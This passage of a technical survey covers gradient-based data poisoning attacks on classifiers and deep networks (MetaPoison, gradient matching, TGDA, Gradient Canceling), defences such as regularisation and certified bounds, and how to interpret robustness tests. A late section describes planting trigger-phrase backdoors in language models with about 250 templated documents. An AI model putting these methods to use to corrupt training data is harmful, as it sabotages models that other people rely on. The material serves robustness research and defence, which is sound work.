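An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, including the trusted validation set the defender uses to choose hyperparameters. An attacker with limited knowledge has to design the poisoning points using similar data or a substitute model and hope that they also work against the target model.

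The attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training set and cannot alter the validation data. Poisoning points must be valid inputs. For example, image pixels may have to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can in principle choose the labels too, but most gradient-based attacks fix the labels and optimise only the features, because labels are discrete and have no gradient.

Most studies in this section assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in most cases, but consider it necessary for analysing the worst case. Muñoz-González and colleagues say such attacks show an upper bound on the damage. But a gradient search may miss the best poisoning points, so the measured damage can fall short of the true worst case, even if it exceeds what a real attacker, who knows less, would cause.

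### From exact formulas to shortened training

The first gradient-based attacks relied on convexity. If L is convex, any parameters where its gradient is zero minimise it globally, so the implicit formula describes exactly how the trained model responds to a poisoning point. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) trace this line of work from Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on support vector machines. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues attacked methods that select features by penalising the weights of a linear model. That year, Mei and Zhu also tested their general framework on logistic regression by searching for a poisoned dataset that would produce weights they had chosen beforehand.

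Inverting H directly takes time proportional to d³. A logistic regression on 28-by-28-pixel images has 785 parameters, so d³ is about 480 million. For the smaller of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' two networks, d³ is about 16 trillion. The attacker has to repeat the inversion every time a poisoning point moves.

Conjugate gradient avoids the inversion but still needs a converged model, and Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that training a deep network precisely enough before every update would take too long. Koh and Liang had avoided this problem by fixing every layer of the network except the last. This left a logistic regression on the network's internal features, which the convex method could handle.

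Muñoz-González and colleagues instead gave up the requirement that training converge. Their search works on one poisoning point at a time:

1. Copy an existing example and change its label.
2. Train the model for T steps with this point in the training set.
3. Compute the hypergradient of V with respect to the point's features by going backwards through the T steps.
4. Move the features a short distance along the hypergradient, and bring any invalid values back into range.
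5. Repeat from step 2 until V hardly rises.

The search optimises multiple poisoning points one at a time, holding the others fixed. The backward pass recovers earlier parameters by the approximate reversal described in the section on time and memory, so its hypergradients are inexact. Attacks that used them still did considerable damage to small models.

### Results on spam, malware and digits

The table gives the main results for attackers with perfect knowledge. Spambase is a set of 4,601 emails, each described by 54 yes-or-no features that record which words it contains. Adaline is a linear classifier trained with squared error.

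| Data | Model | Clean training examples | Poisoning | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Logistic regression and Adaline | 100 | 15% | rises to as much as 30% |
| Spambase | Network with 10 hidden units | 100 | 15% | rises to as much as 25% |
| MNIST, all digits | Logistic regression | 1,000 | under 6% | almost doubles |
| MNIST, eights into threes | Logistic regression | 1,000 | under 4% | from about 20% to 50% on eights |
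| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 points | from 2% to 4.3% |
| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 10 points | no significant change |

The malware test used 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs, described by 400 features of their behaviour. The training set again had only 100 examples. The damage was similar to that on Spambase, except that the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

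The optimised points increased error much more than random mislabelling did. In the test on three digits, ten optimised points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

With only 100 training examples, however, each poisoning point has a large influence on the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cited evidence in 2020 that the same fraction of poisoning does less damage when the training set is larger, because the learner is more stable. But a larger set does not reliably protect the model. Costa and colleagues trained logistic regression on about 1,400 Spambase emails and found that 5% poisoning lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

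Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested attackers who did not know the learning algorithm. Poisoning points designed on one linear model damaged the other linear model about as much as the one they were designed on. They did less harm to the small network, though its error still rose noticeably. Points designed on the network did much less harm to the linear models.

The attack was weakest against the convolutional network, which has over 450,000 parameters and was almost unaffected. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resistant to very small amounts of poisoning. They also observed that the poisoning images for this network looked identical to the originals, while those for logistic regression were visibly altered. They suggested that the shape of the network's decision function might be the reason, but given how little effect the attack had, the search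 may just have made little progress. The experiment showed that one can compute a hypergradient through all layers of a deep network, but not that the resulting points do much harm.

### Counting the computation

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised their MNIST images in batches of 350, or 274,400 pixel values. Each batch received 180 updates, and the network trained for 700 steps before each one.

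Without a hypergradient, finite differences could measure the slope of V for each pixel, but a single update would take one training run with the current images and another for every pixel, or 274,401 runs. Reverse accumulation takes one run and one backward pass, whatever the number of pixels. It needs one Hessian-vector product and one mixed product per step, so the whole batch requires 700 × 180 = 126,000 of each.

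The table repeats the calculation for four of their six attacks.

| Attack | Pixel values | Training steps per update | Updates | Hessian-vector products | Training runs with finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 274,400 | 140 | 140 | 19,600 | 38 million |
| Network, MNIST | 274,400 | 700 | 180 | 126,000 | 49 million |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 1,075,200 | 500 | 120 | 60,000 | 129 million |
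| Network, CIFAR-10 | 1,075,200 | 800 | 120 | 96,000 | 129 million |

The attack on the CIFAR-10 network has almost four times as many pixel values as the MNIST one but needs fewer products, because it uses fewer updates. Extra pixels add some work, since each mixed product returns one number per pixel, but the same pass through the network computes all of these numbers.

Reverse accumulation takes about as much computation per update as three or four training runs, which is roughly 70,000 to 90,000 times less than finite differences for the MNIST network. If one training step took a millisecond, the 180 updates would take six to eight minutes with reverse accumulation and about 400 days with finite differences.

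For a single regularisation strength, finite differences need only two training runs, which take less computation than the backward pass in reverse accumulation. Reverse accumulation is a convenience when tuning a few hyperparameters, but gradient-based poisoning of images would be impractical without it.

In the full experiment, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues raised the share of poisoning points to 35% of the training set in five batches, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data. For the MNIST network, that comes to 6.3 million Hessian-vector products for each regularisation setting.

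Two details of the search affect how far its results apply. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divided each hypergradient for the poisoning points by its length, so only its direction mattered and an error in its scale would have had no effect. In the attacks on neural networks, they also drew new starting parameters before every update, which makes the points less dependent on one random seed.

### A local search on an NP-hard problem

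These counts cover following a gradient to a local optimum, not finding the most damaging points. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also restrict their search by freezing each batch of 350 images before starting the next, even if different early images would have worked better with the later ones.

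Costa and colleagues measured how much harder the exact problem is by attacking regularised logistic regression on eight datasets, none with more than 57 features, using poisoning points equal to 5–20% of the training data. A standard local solver, run from five random starting points, took less than a second on average for seven of the datasets and between 8 and 68 seconds for Spambase. The attacks lowered accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

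They then gave a global solver an hour for each of the 128 combinations of four problem versions, eight datasets and four amounts of poisoning. It did not prove any attack optimal. The solver also produces an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause. With the better formulation, this limit was between 4% and 78% above the loss from the best attack found.

An upper limit on the loss an attack can cause can be informative even if the solver runs out of time. On Spambase with 5% poisoning, the limit was only 6% above the loss from the best attack found, so no choice of features for those poisoning points could have raised the loss on the clean training data much further. On a breast-cancer dataset with the same share of poisoning, the limit was 62% above, so the local search may have missed a much stronger attack.

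*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst attack and a proof that no other is worse. The paper applies this method only to linear models. On an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver proved optimality within an hour only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more flips, it still gave a valid but looser limit on the damage. The proof assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed data order, so it covers only one random seed.

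Other certification methods scale to larger models by overestimating what an attacker can do. Sosnin and colleagues found that in all their experiments these methods could guarantee only that accuracy would not fall below 0%, which they attribute to their datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

### Regularisation as a defence

Hypergradients can also help the defender. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had made learners look too fragile by keeping the regularisation strength fixed however much poisoning they added. Xiao and colleagues, for example, had found linear classifiers very vulnerable under every type of regularisation they tried. A defender who tunes the strength after the poisoning might choose a higher value.

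In the one-weight model, the trained weight is w = a/(1 + λ), and V = ½(w − 1)². The attacker changes the training datum a from 3 to either 4.5 or −3, and the table shows V for three ways of choosing λ.

| Choice of λ | Clean, a = 3 | a = 4.5 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on clean data, then fixed at 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Tuned again after the attack | 0 | 0 | close to 0.5 |

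A large fixed λ limits the damage but performs poorly when there is no attack. Retuning λ works well in all three cases. It undoes the first attack completely by raising λ to 3.5. In the second attack, the datum pulls the weight in the wrong direction, so the best the defender can do is make λ very large, which shrinks the weight to almost zero.

#### The experiment

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this idea by optimising the poisoning points and the regularisation strength together, updating both after each backward pass.

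The tasks were telling zeros from eights in MNIST, trousers from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), and aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training images and a trusted validation set of 500 images, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the learned regularisation strength with no regularisation and with a large fixed value. For logistic regression, they also compared it with a value chosen by cross-validation on clean data.

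The test error of logistic regression rose sharply with more poisoning when the model had no regularisation or used the regularisation strength chosen on clean data. The large fixed strength limited the rise but made the model underfit when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. With the learned strength, the model did about as well on clean data as the unregularised one, and its error rose only moderately under attack. At high levels of poisoning, it performed much like the model with the large fixed strength.

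The learned regularisation strength increased with the share of poisoning and then levelled off. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, gave similar protection. Both depend on the trusted validation set. Cross-validation on the poisoned training data would lose this advantage, because the validation folds would also contain poisoning points.

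A larger trusted set does not always help the defender, since the attacker in this threat model can see it too. Without regularisation, a larger set made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the poisoning points no longer overfitted the validation images. When the regularisation strength was learned, a smaller set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a higher one on CIFAR-10. Learning the strength was better than not regularising for every set size tested.

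In the formula for this experiment, the defender chooses the regularisation strength first and the attacker responds. In practice the defender usually moves second, tuning a model on data the attacker has already poisoned. Moving second can only help the defender, so an exact solution would, if anything, overstate the damage. But the gradient search is not guaranteed to find an exact solution. For networks trained on heavily poisoned data, the large fixed strength sometimes did slightly better than the learned one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the search settling on a poor value.

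#### Separate strengths for each layer

Regularisation made a bigger difference for the neural networks than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to shift the decision boundary.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also learned a separate regularisation strength for each of the three layers. As poisoning increased, the strengths for the second and output layers rose faster than the first layer's. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's strength began to rise faster once poisoning reached 20%. They conclude that the later layers may be more vulnerable, but that a very strong attack affects the whole network.

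This is indirect evidence, because the best strength for a layer also depends on its size and on the scale of its weights. Using a separate strength for each layer gave test errors very similar to those with a single strength for the whole network, so the layer-by-layer version is more useful for diagnosis than for defence.

#### Limits of the evidence

All three tasks have only two classes, and the networks have two hidden layers and fewer than 200,000 parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks and left targeted ones to future work. They also did not combine regularisation with other defences, such as removing suspicious examples.

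The defender needs trusted data that represent the real task, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that poor trusted data could limit the model's performance.

The smaller damage to regularised models could also be partly due to a less successful search. Results from an attack that does not use hypergradients make it less likely that this is the full explanation.

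### Poisoning linear classifiers without bilevel optimisation

Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether poisoning a linear classifier requires such elaborate attacks. Their heuristic places each poisoning point where examples of one class are most concentrated and gives it the label of another class. It estimates the concentration from a separate set of examples, so it doesn't need the training set or the model, and it requires no retraining.

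The search also has far fewer variables, because each poisoning image is a weighted combination of existing images and only the weights vary. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, instead of 784 and 3,072 pixel values.

Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with bilevel attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression, using 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10. The heuristic reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. The table shows how long it took to produce enough poisoning points to make up 20% of the training set, with the stronger of two regularisation settings.

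| Classifier and task | Bilevel attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, fours and zeros | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, fours and zeros | 261 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

The almost 1,900-fold difference in the last row reflects a particular implementation of an older bilevel attack, and the comparison did not include reverse accumulation. Bilevel attacks on linear models are not always slow. Costa and colleagues' local solver usually attacked logistic regression in under a second, though on data with far fewer features.

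The accuracy results matter more for measuring robustness. With perfect knowledge and an exact search, the bilevel attack would reach at least as high a validation loss as any heuristic limited to the same number of points and the same labels. If a heuristic does more damage, either the bilevel search has stopped at a poor local optimum or a higher loss has not produced more errors. Costa and colleagues found a clear case of the second on Spambase, where raising the share of poisoned data from 5% to 20% increased the loss on clean training data by about 10%, while the drop in test accuracy stayed at about 26 points. A robustness test on a linear classifier should therefore include simple attacks as well as gradient-based ones, and report the most damaging result.

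The heuristic attack by Cinà and colleagues provides separate evidence that regularisation helps. It also reduced accuracy more for weakly regularised classifiers than for strongly regularised ones. The heuristic does not use the model, so regularisation cannot have made its search for poisoning points less successful.

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), which examines defences against this heuristic, also attributes the appeal of such shortcuts to the difficulty of solving the bilevel problem. However, the heuristic was designed to exploit a weakness of linear models. A straight boundary cannot go around a few mislabelled points in the middle of a class, so the whole boundary shifts. A neural network can fit such points while changing its predictions very little elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers to future work.

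## What optimised poisoning achieves against deep networks

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten optimised images to the training set of a convolutional network and found almost no effect on its error. A weak search for damaging images, rather than deep networks' resistance to poisoning, probably explains much of this result, because later attacks have done far more harm to similar networks.

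### The 2017 test

Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The same procedure more than doubled the error of logistic regression, so the code worked on at least one model.

Several features of the test limited the attack. It used only ten poisoning images, less than 1% of the training data. The search went through them only twice and was designed to keep the number of training updates low. The hypergradients were also inexact because the attack reversed training only approximately. Muñoz-González and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned a more systematic evaluation.

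*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of poisoning research, still described it as unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings.

### Short unrolling over several networks

Targeted attacks succeeded first. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried to make newly trained networks assign one chosen test image to a chosen wrong class. Their attacker may slightly alter a small share of the training images, but the labels stay correct.

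The 2017 attack differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps of a single network. MetaPoison differentiates through only two steps, but does so for 24 networks at different stages of training and averages the results. Between updates to the poison, each network trains for another epoch. When a network finishes training, it restarts from new random parameters.

Averaging matters because the attacker does not know the starting parameters or the data order of the final training run. Someone tuning hyperparameters usually controls both. Huang and colleagues found that images optimised on a single network overfitted to its current parameters and did not steer new networks towards the wrong class.

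Huang and colleagues call MetaPoison a first-order method, but it uses second derivatives. Unrolling two steps requires two mixed products and one Hessian-vector product per network, by the backward recursion for unrolled differentiation. They justify the short unrolling partly by citing Shaban and colleagues' proof that the truncation error falls exponentially with the number of steps. That proof needs a curvature condition that deep networks generally do not meet, so the experiments are better support for the short unrolling.

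In these experiments, the attack altered CIFAR-10 training images for each of ten target images, and six networks were trained from scratch on each poisoned dataset. With 1% of the training images altered (500 images), the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. An earlier heuristic, which makes poisoning images resemble the target in the network's internal features, never succeeded. Accuracy on other images hardly changed unless 10% of the training images were altered.

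These results show that optimised images can control a deep network's output on a chosen input, but not that they can greatly reduce its overall accuracy, which requires changing many predictions at once. When Lu and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to that goal in 2022, adding 3% poisoned data lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by only 2.1 percentage points.

### Matching gradients

MetaPoison needs a lot of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that one attack takes as much as roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Their own method takes about as much as one epoch, apart from training the model it starts from. It works at fixed parameters:

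1. Train a network on clean data and keep its parameters fixed from then on.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label.
3. Compute s, the sum of the loss gradients on the poisoning images with their correct labels.
4. Alter the pixels slightly so that s points more nearly in the direction of g, and repeat from step 3.

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the loss on the poisoning images also pushes the network towards the wrong answer on the target. The method minimises

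B = 1 − g·s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖),

which is zero when the directions agree. The derivative of B with respect to the pixels is Mq, where M is the mixed second-derivative matrix for the poisoning images and q is the derivative of B with respect to s. For example, if g = (1, 0) and s = (1, 1), then q is about (−0.35, 0.35). Moving the pixels against Mq therefore tends to increase the first entry of s and reduce the second.

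The search holds the parameters fixed, so it needs no Hessian-vector products. This removes most of the computation, but the search no longer accounts for how training responds to the poisoning images. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the wrong label falls if the gradients stay sufficiently aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. The search aligns them only at the parameters of one trained network, so whether the alignment carries over to other parameters is an empirical question.

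It carried over well enough to work on ImageNet. The attack compromised a ResNet-34 trained from scratch by altering about 1,200 photographs, or 0.1% of the training images, with each pixel changed by less than 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker knew the architecture but not the starting parameters or the order of the batches. To keep the poisoning effective under random cropping and flipping during training, Geiping and colleagues applied the same operations during the search and differentiated through them.

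### Raising the overall error

Lu and colleagues returned to indiscriminate attacks in 2022 with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which Liao and colleagues later used to test KFAC. TGDA uses the implicit formula and solves for q with conjugate gradient and Hessian-vector products. Its outer variables are the parameters of a second network, which takes clean images and their labels and produces altered images. The number of outer variables therefore does not depend on the number of poisoning images, and the attack can create thousands of these images together.

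The model under attack takes 20 training steps for every update of the second network. Without those steps, the attack had almost no effect. Reversing the ratio to 20 attack updates per training step increased the damage to a fully connected network from 1.5 to 1.7 points but took ten times as much computation. The same attack could therefore do more damage than TGDA's results showed.

Poisoning 3% of the CIFAR-10 training data lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.0% to 89.4%. This attack did more than twice as much damage as MetaPoison, but it took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

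#### Gradient Canceling

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) avoided differentiating through training. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, first changes a trained model's parameters directly to produce a bad model that is still fairly close to the original. It then searches for poisoning images that make the gradient of the training loss zero at the bad parameters, so that training would stop there.

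The attack minimises ½‖r‖², where r is the training gradient at those parameters with the poisoning images included. The derivative of this objective with respect to the poisoning images is Mr, a single mixed product. As with gradient matching, the parameters stay fixed, so the search needs neither Hessian-vector products nor repeated training.

In the one-weight model (a = 3, λ = 0.5), suppose the attacker wants a trained weight of 3 instead of 2. The training gradient at w = 3 is (3 − 3) + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the mixed derivative for the training datum a is −1, so Mr is −1.5. A gradient descent step of size 1 subtracts this from a, raising it to 4.5. The gradient at w = 3 is then zero, and retraining gives a weight of 3. In a deep network, a zero gradient at the target weights is weaker evidence of success, because training may end at a different point where the gradient is also zero.

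The table shows the accuracy lost to each attack on MNIST, in percentage points, after retraining with added poisoning images equal in number to 3% of the clean training set.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| TGDA | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
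| Gradient Canceling, clipped pixels | 11.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Gradient Canceling, unclipped pixels | 22.8 | 6.1 | 9.6 |

The convolutional network had an error of 0.9% when trained on clean data. The 2017 attack barely changed that error, while the clipped version of Gradient Canceling multiplied it by almost eight. The 2017 attack took 2,153 hours on this network, compared with 75 hours for TGDA.

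Clipping keeps the poisoned pixels within the range of the clean images. The unclipped results are less realistic because unclipped images may not be valid inputs. These images are also easier to filter out. Sever, a defence that removes training examples whose gradients are outliers, recovered 4.0 of the 9.6 points that the convolutional network lost to unclipped images, but only 1.5 of the 5.9 points it lost to clipped ones.

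On CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points with 3% poisoned data. This figure later turned out to depend heavily on the experimental conditions.

#### A threshold for reaching chosen parameters

Lu and colleagues also calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make a model reach chosen bad parameters. For two-class logistic regression, let c be the dot product of the bad parameters with the clean training gradient at those parameters. If the total gradient is zero, its dot product with the parameters is also zero, so the poisoning examples must contribute −c.

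If t is the model's score for the correct class, each poisoning example adds −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the dot product, and this amount is never below about −0.28. The number of poisoning examples, as a fraction of the clean training set, must therefore be at least c/0.28, which is about 18% when c = 0.05. Linear regression with squared error has no such threshold, because a single example can contribute an unlimited amount.

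For neural networks, a similar formula gives the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to produce a given set of parameters, though that amount may not be enough. For the ResNet-18's bad parameters, the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive in practice, gives a threshold of 129% of the clean training set. The proven minimum for ten classes is about a quarter of that, or roughly a third of the clean training set. Yet 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 when the attacker changed the parameters directly. Poisoning below the minimum cannot produce those exact parameters, but it can still do most of the damage.

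### Exact hypergradients on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues went back to differentiating through the whole training run, but with exact hypergradients from REPLAY and a smoother training procedure. They split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker replace 1,000 of the training images (2.5%). The search started from the original images and followed these steps:

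1. Draw new starting parameters and a new data order, and train a ResNet-9 on the current dataset.
2. Compute the hypergradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Move each outer variable by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this loss, and bring invalid values back into range.
4. Repeat with the altered images.

The main text describes a 12-epoch training run, which takes 1,920 steps with batches of 250 images. Each update therefore needs about 1,920 Hessian-vector products and as many mixed products, or about 2,880 of each if the run lasts 18 epochs, as the appendix lists. Gradient Canceling needs one mixed product per update, after a one-off search for the bad parameters.

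The poisoned images lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The drop of 14 points was more than five times the percentage of images altered, whereas the drop caused by TGDA was less than twice the percentage of images added.

In the same setting, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy by less than one point, compared with 13.7 points in the 2023 paper. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that pixel values be valid. This may not fully explain it, since clipping removed only about 40–50% of the damage on MNIST. The two experiments also used different networks, and one replaced images while the other added them.

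Engstrom and colleagues optimised the labels as well as the pixels, representing each label as probabilities for the ten classes. Lu and colleagues changed only the pixels in their own experiments, so some of Engstrom and colleagues' advantage could also come from the labels. Engstrom and colleagues kept the pixels within the valid range but did not require them to stay close to the original images, so their attack is easier to notice than MetaPoison or gradient matching.

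#### A standard training procedure

An attacker cannot normally make the defender use a smoother training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard version of the network, without the changes that improve metasmoothness. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop in the smooth version.

A tester can therefore optimise the poisoning images on the smooth network, where hypergradients are reliable, and then measure the damage on the standard one. The 82.6% figure may understate the standard network's vulnerability, because the images were optimised for the smooth network.

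### Was it the networks or the gradients?

The MNIST table is the most direct evidence on the 2017 question. With the same convolutional network and share of poisoned data, changing the attack raised the damage from 0.1 to 5.9 points. The network therefore seemed to resist the first attack mostly because the attack's search failed. The CIFAR-10 results show that a deeper network can also lose far more accuracy than early attacks suggested, even when every pixel is valid.

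Inexact hypergradients were probably only part of the problem. The later attacks also optimised many images together, used more poisoning images, and in some cases avoided bilevel optimisation. Gradient Canceling did better on MNIST than two attacks that approximate the hypergradient, so a simpler objective can work better than a poor approximation of the bilevel one. Liao and colleagues' KFAC test gives clearer evidence of the solver's effect, because changing only the solver made TGDA much more damaging.

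The 2017 conclusion was partly right. Logistic regression lost more accuracy than either network under every attack in the table, although some of that difference could be because logistic regression is easier to attack well. None of the later experiments directly matches the original test, which used ten poisoning images among a thousand, so networks may still be fairly resistant to such a small number of images.

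### Backdoors in language models

Some of the most striking poisoning results for language models did not need derivatives. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular phrase in the input triggers. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on far more clean data than the smallest.

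The documents followed a simple template that taught the model to produce meaningless text after the trigger phrase. The researchers did not optimise them with hypergradients, so they did not need Hessian-vector products or mixed products.

Planting a backdoor is easier than lowering overall accuracy, because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger phrase and so provide little evidence against the behaviour that the poisoned documents teach. An indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower overall accuracy, has to outweigh clean examples of the same task. This difference may explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data for backdoors, whereas Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on a digit classifier became weaker as the training set grew, even with the poisoned share fixed at 3%.

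Second derivatives could still help attacks on language models, either by serving goals for which no simple template exists or by reducing the number of documents needed. However, Lee and colleagues found that hypergradient scores barely carry over from one seed to another, so using them to choose harmful documents would take a great deal of computation.

### Interpreting a failed attack

A failed attack shows that one search, with a certain amount of computation, did not find damaging data. To learn more, a robustness tester has to find out where the attack failed:

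- **V does not rise on the network used for the search.** The optimisation itself has failed, and the result says little about the learner. Checking the hypergradient against retraining is the natural next step.
- **V rises, but only with the original seed.** The poisoning data have overfitted to one training run. Averaging over several networks may help, as in MetaPoison.
- **V rises with new seeds, but test accuracy does not fall.** The data may have overfitted to the validation set, or the loss may have risen without changing many predictions.
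- **The attack works on a smooth or substitute network but not on the real one.** The poisoning data do not transfer, and an attack optimised directly on the real learner might still succeed.

Testing the code on a learner known to be vulnerable is useful, but passing is not enough. The 2017 attack worked on logistic regression but missed most of the damage possible on a convolutional network.

Lu and colleagues found that poisoned images optimised against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.2 points, while images optimised against logistic regression itself lowered it by only 2.8 points. Both attacks had the same budget, so the optimisation against logistic regression had missed a more damaging set of images.

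A weak attack can also give the wrong ranking of learners by robustness. The convolutional network lost less accuracy than the fully connected one under TGDA, but more under Gradient Canceling. Trying several kinds of attack therefore matters just as much when comparing two learners, for instance with and without a defence such as stronger regularisation.

Failed attacks are more informative when different attacks all level off at a similar, low amount of damage as they are given more computation. Even then, the measured damage is only a lower bound on the worst case. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because anyone can retrain on the poisoned data and measure the damage, even if the hypergradients used to create the poison were inaccurate.

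### Changing the seed, architecture or data order

The damage from a successful attack may depend on details of the training run, such as the starting parameters and data order. Attacks that vary these two during the search tend to remain effective when they change. MetaPoison reports success rates on newly initialised networks. Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy after every update, using a network with new starting parameters and a newly shuffled training set.

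Huang and colleagues also changed the training settings without optimising the images again. Large changes in learning rate or batch size reduced the success rate somewhat, as did random cropping and flipping, but the attack still worked in most cases.

Architecture can matter more. Poisoned images that Huang and colleagues made with a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but images made with a VGG13 were much less effective on the ResNet20. They suggest the VGG13's lack of batch normalisation might be the reason. On a commercial training service that hides its architecture and settings, images made with the ResNet20 succeeded more than 15% of the time when they made up 0.5% of the data.

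Lu and colleagues found an even larger asymmetry with TGDA on MNIST. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for each combination of models.

| Images optimised against | Damage to logistic regression | Damage to fully connected network | Damage to convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fully connected network | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Convolutional network | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

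Only the images designed for the convolutional network worked well on all three models. In the 2017 test, such images had done no more harm to logistic regression than random mislabelling, perhaps because the search in that test had barely altered them. A tester who tries only one substitute model could therefore find that an attack transfers well or that it hardly transfers at all.

A robustness figure should include the spread of results across seeds as well as the average. If the defender's architecture is uncertain, the test should vary both the architecture used to make the poisoning data and the one used to measure the damage.

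### Certified bounds

A certified bound is an upper limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do. It holds regardless of how well a search finds damaging attacks.

The defence Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) provides such bounds. It splits the training set into many separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each added poisoning example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for the correct class and 900 for the runner-up, an attacker needs at least 450 poisoning examples to change the result, because each one narrows the gap by at most two votes.

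Lu and colleagues tested DPA on MNIST with poisoning images equal to 0.8% of the clean training set. With 3,000 convolutional networks, the certified accuracy was 50%. Gradient Canceling lowered the actual accuracy from 93.2% to about 91.6%. Together, the certificate and the attack place the accuracy under the worst possible attack between 50% and about 91.6%.

The defence also reduced clean accuracy, from 99.1% for a single network to 93.2% for the 3,000 networks combined. Each of the 3,000 trained on about 20 images at most. The same attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 2.8 points, to about 96.4%. The undefended network was therefore more accurate under this attack than the defended one, although it had no guarantee against stronger attacks.

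A certificate applies only to the defended learner and the stated budget, and it can be too loose to be useful, as Sosnin and colleagues found. Unlike a certificate, Lu and colleagues' proven threshold for reaching chosen parameters does not limit the loss of accuracy. Researchers testing robustness should report any available certificate with the strongest attack found, because the worst case lies between them.
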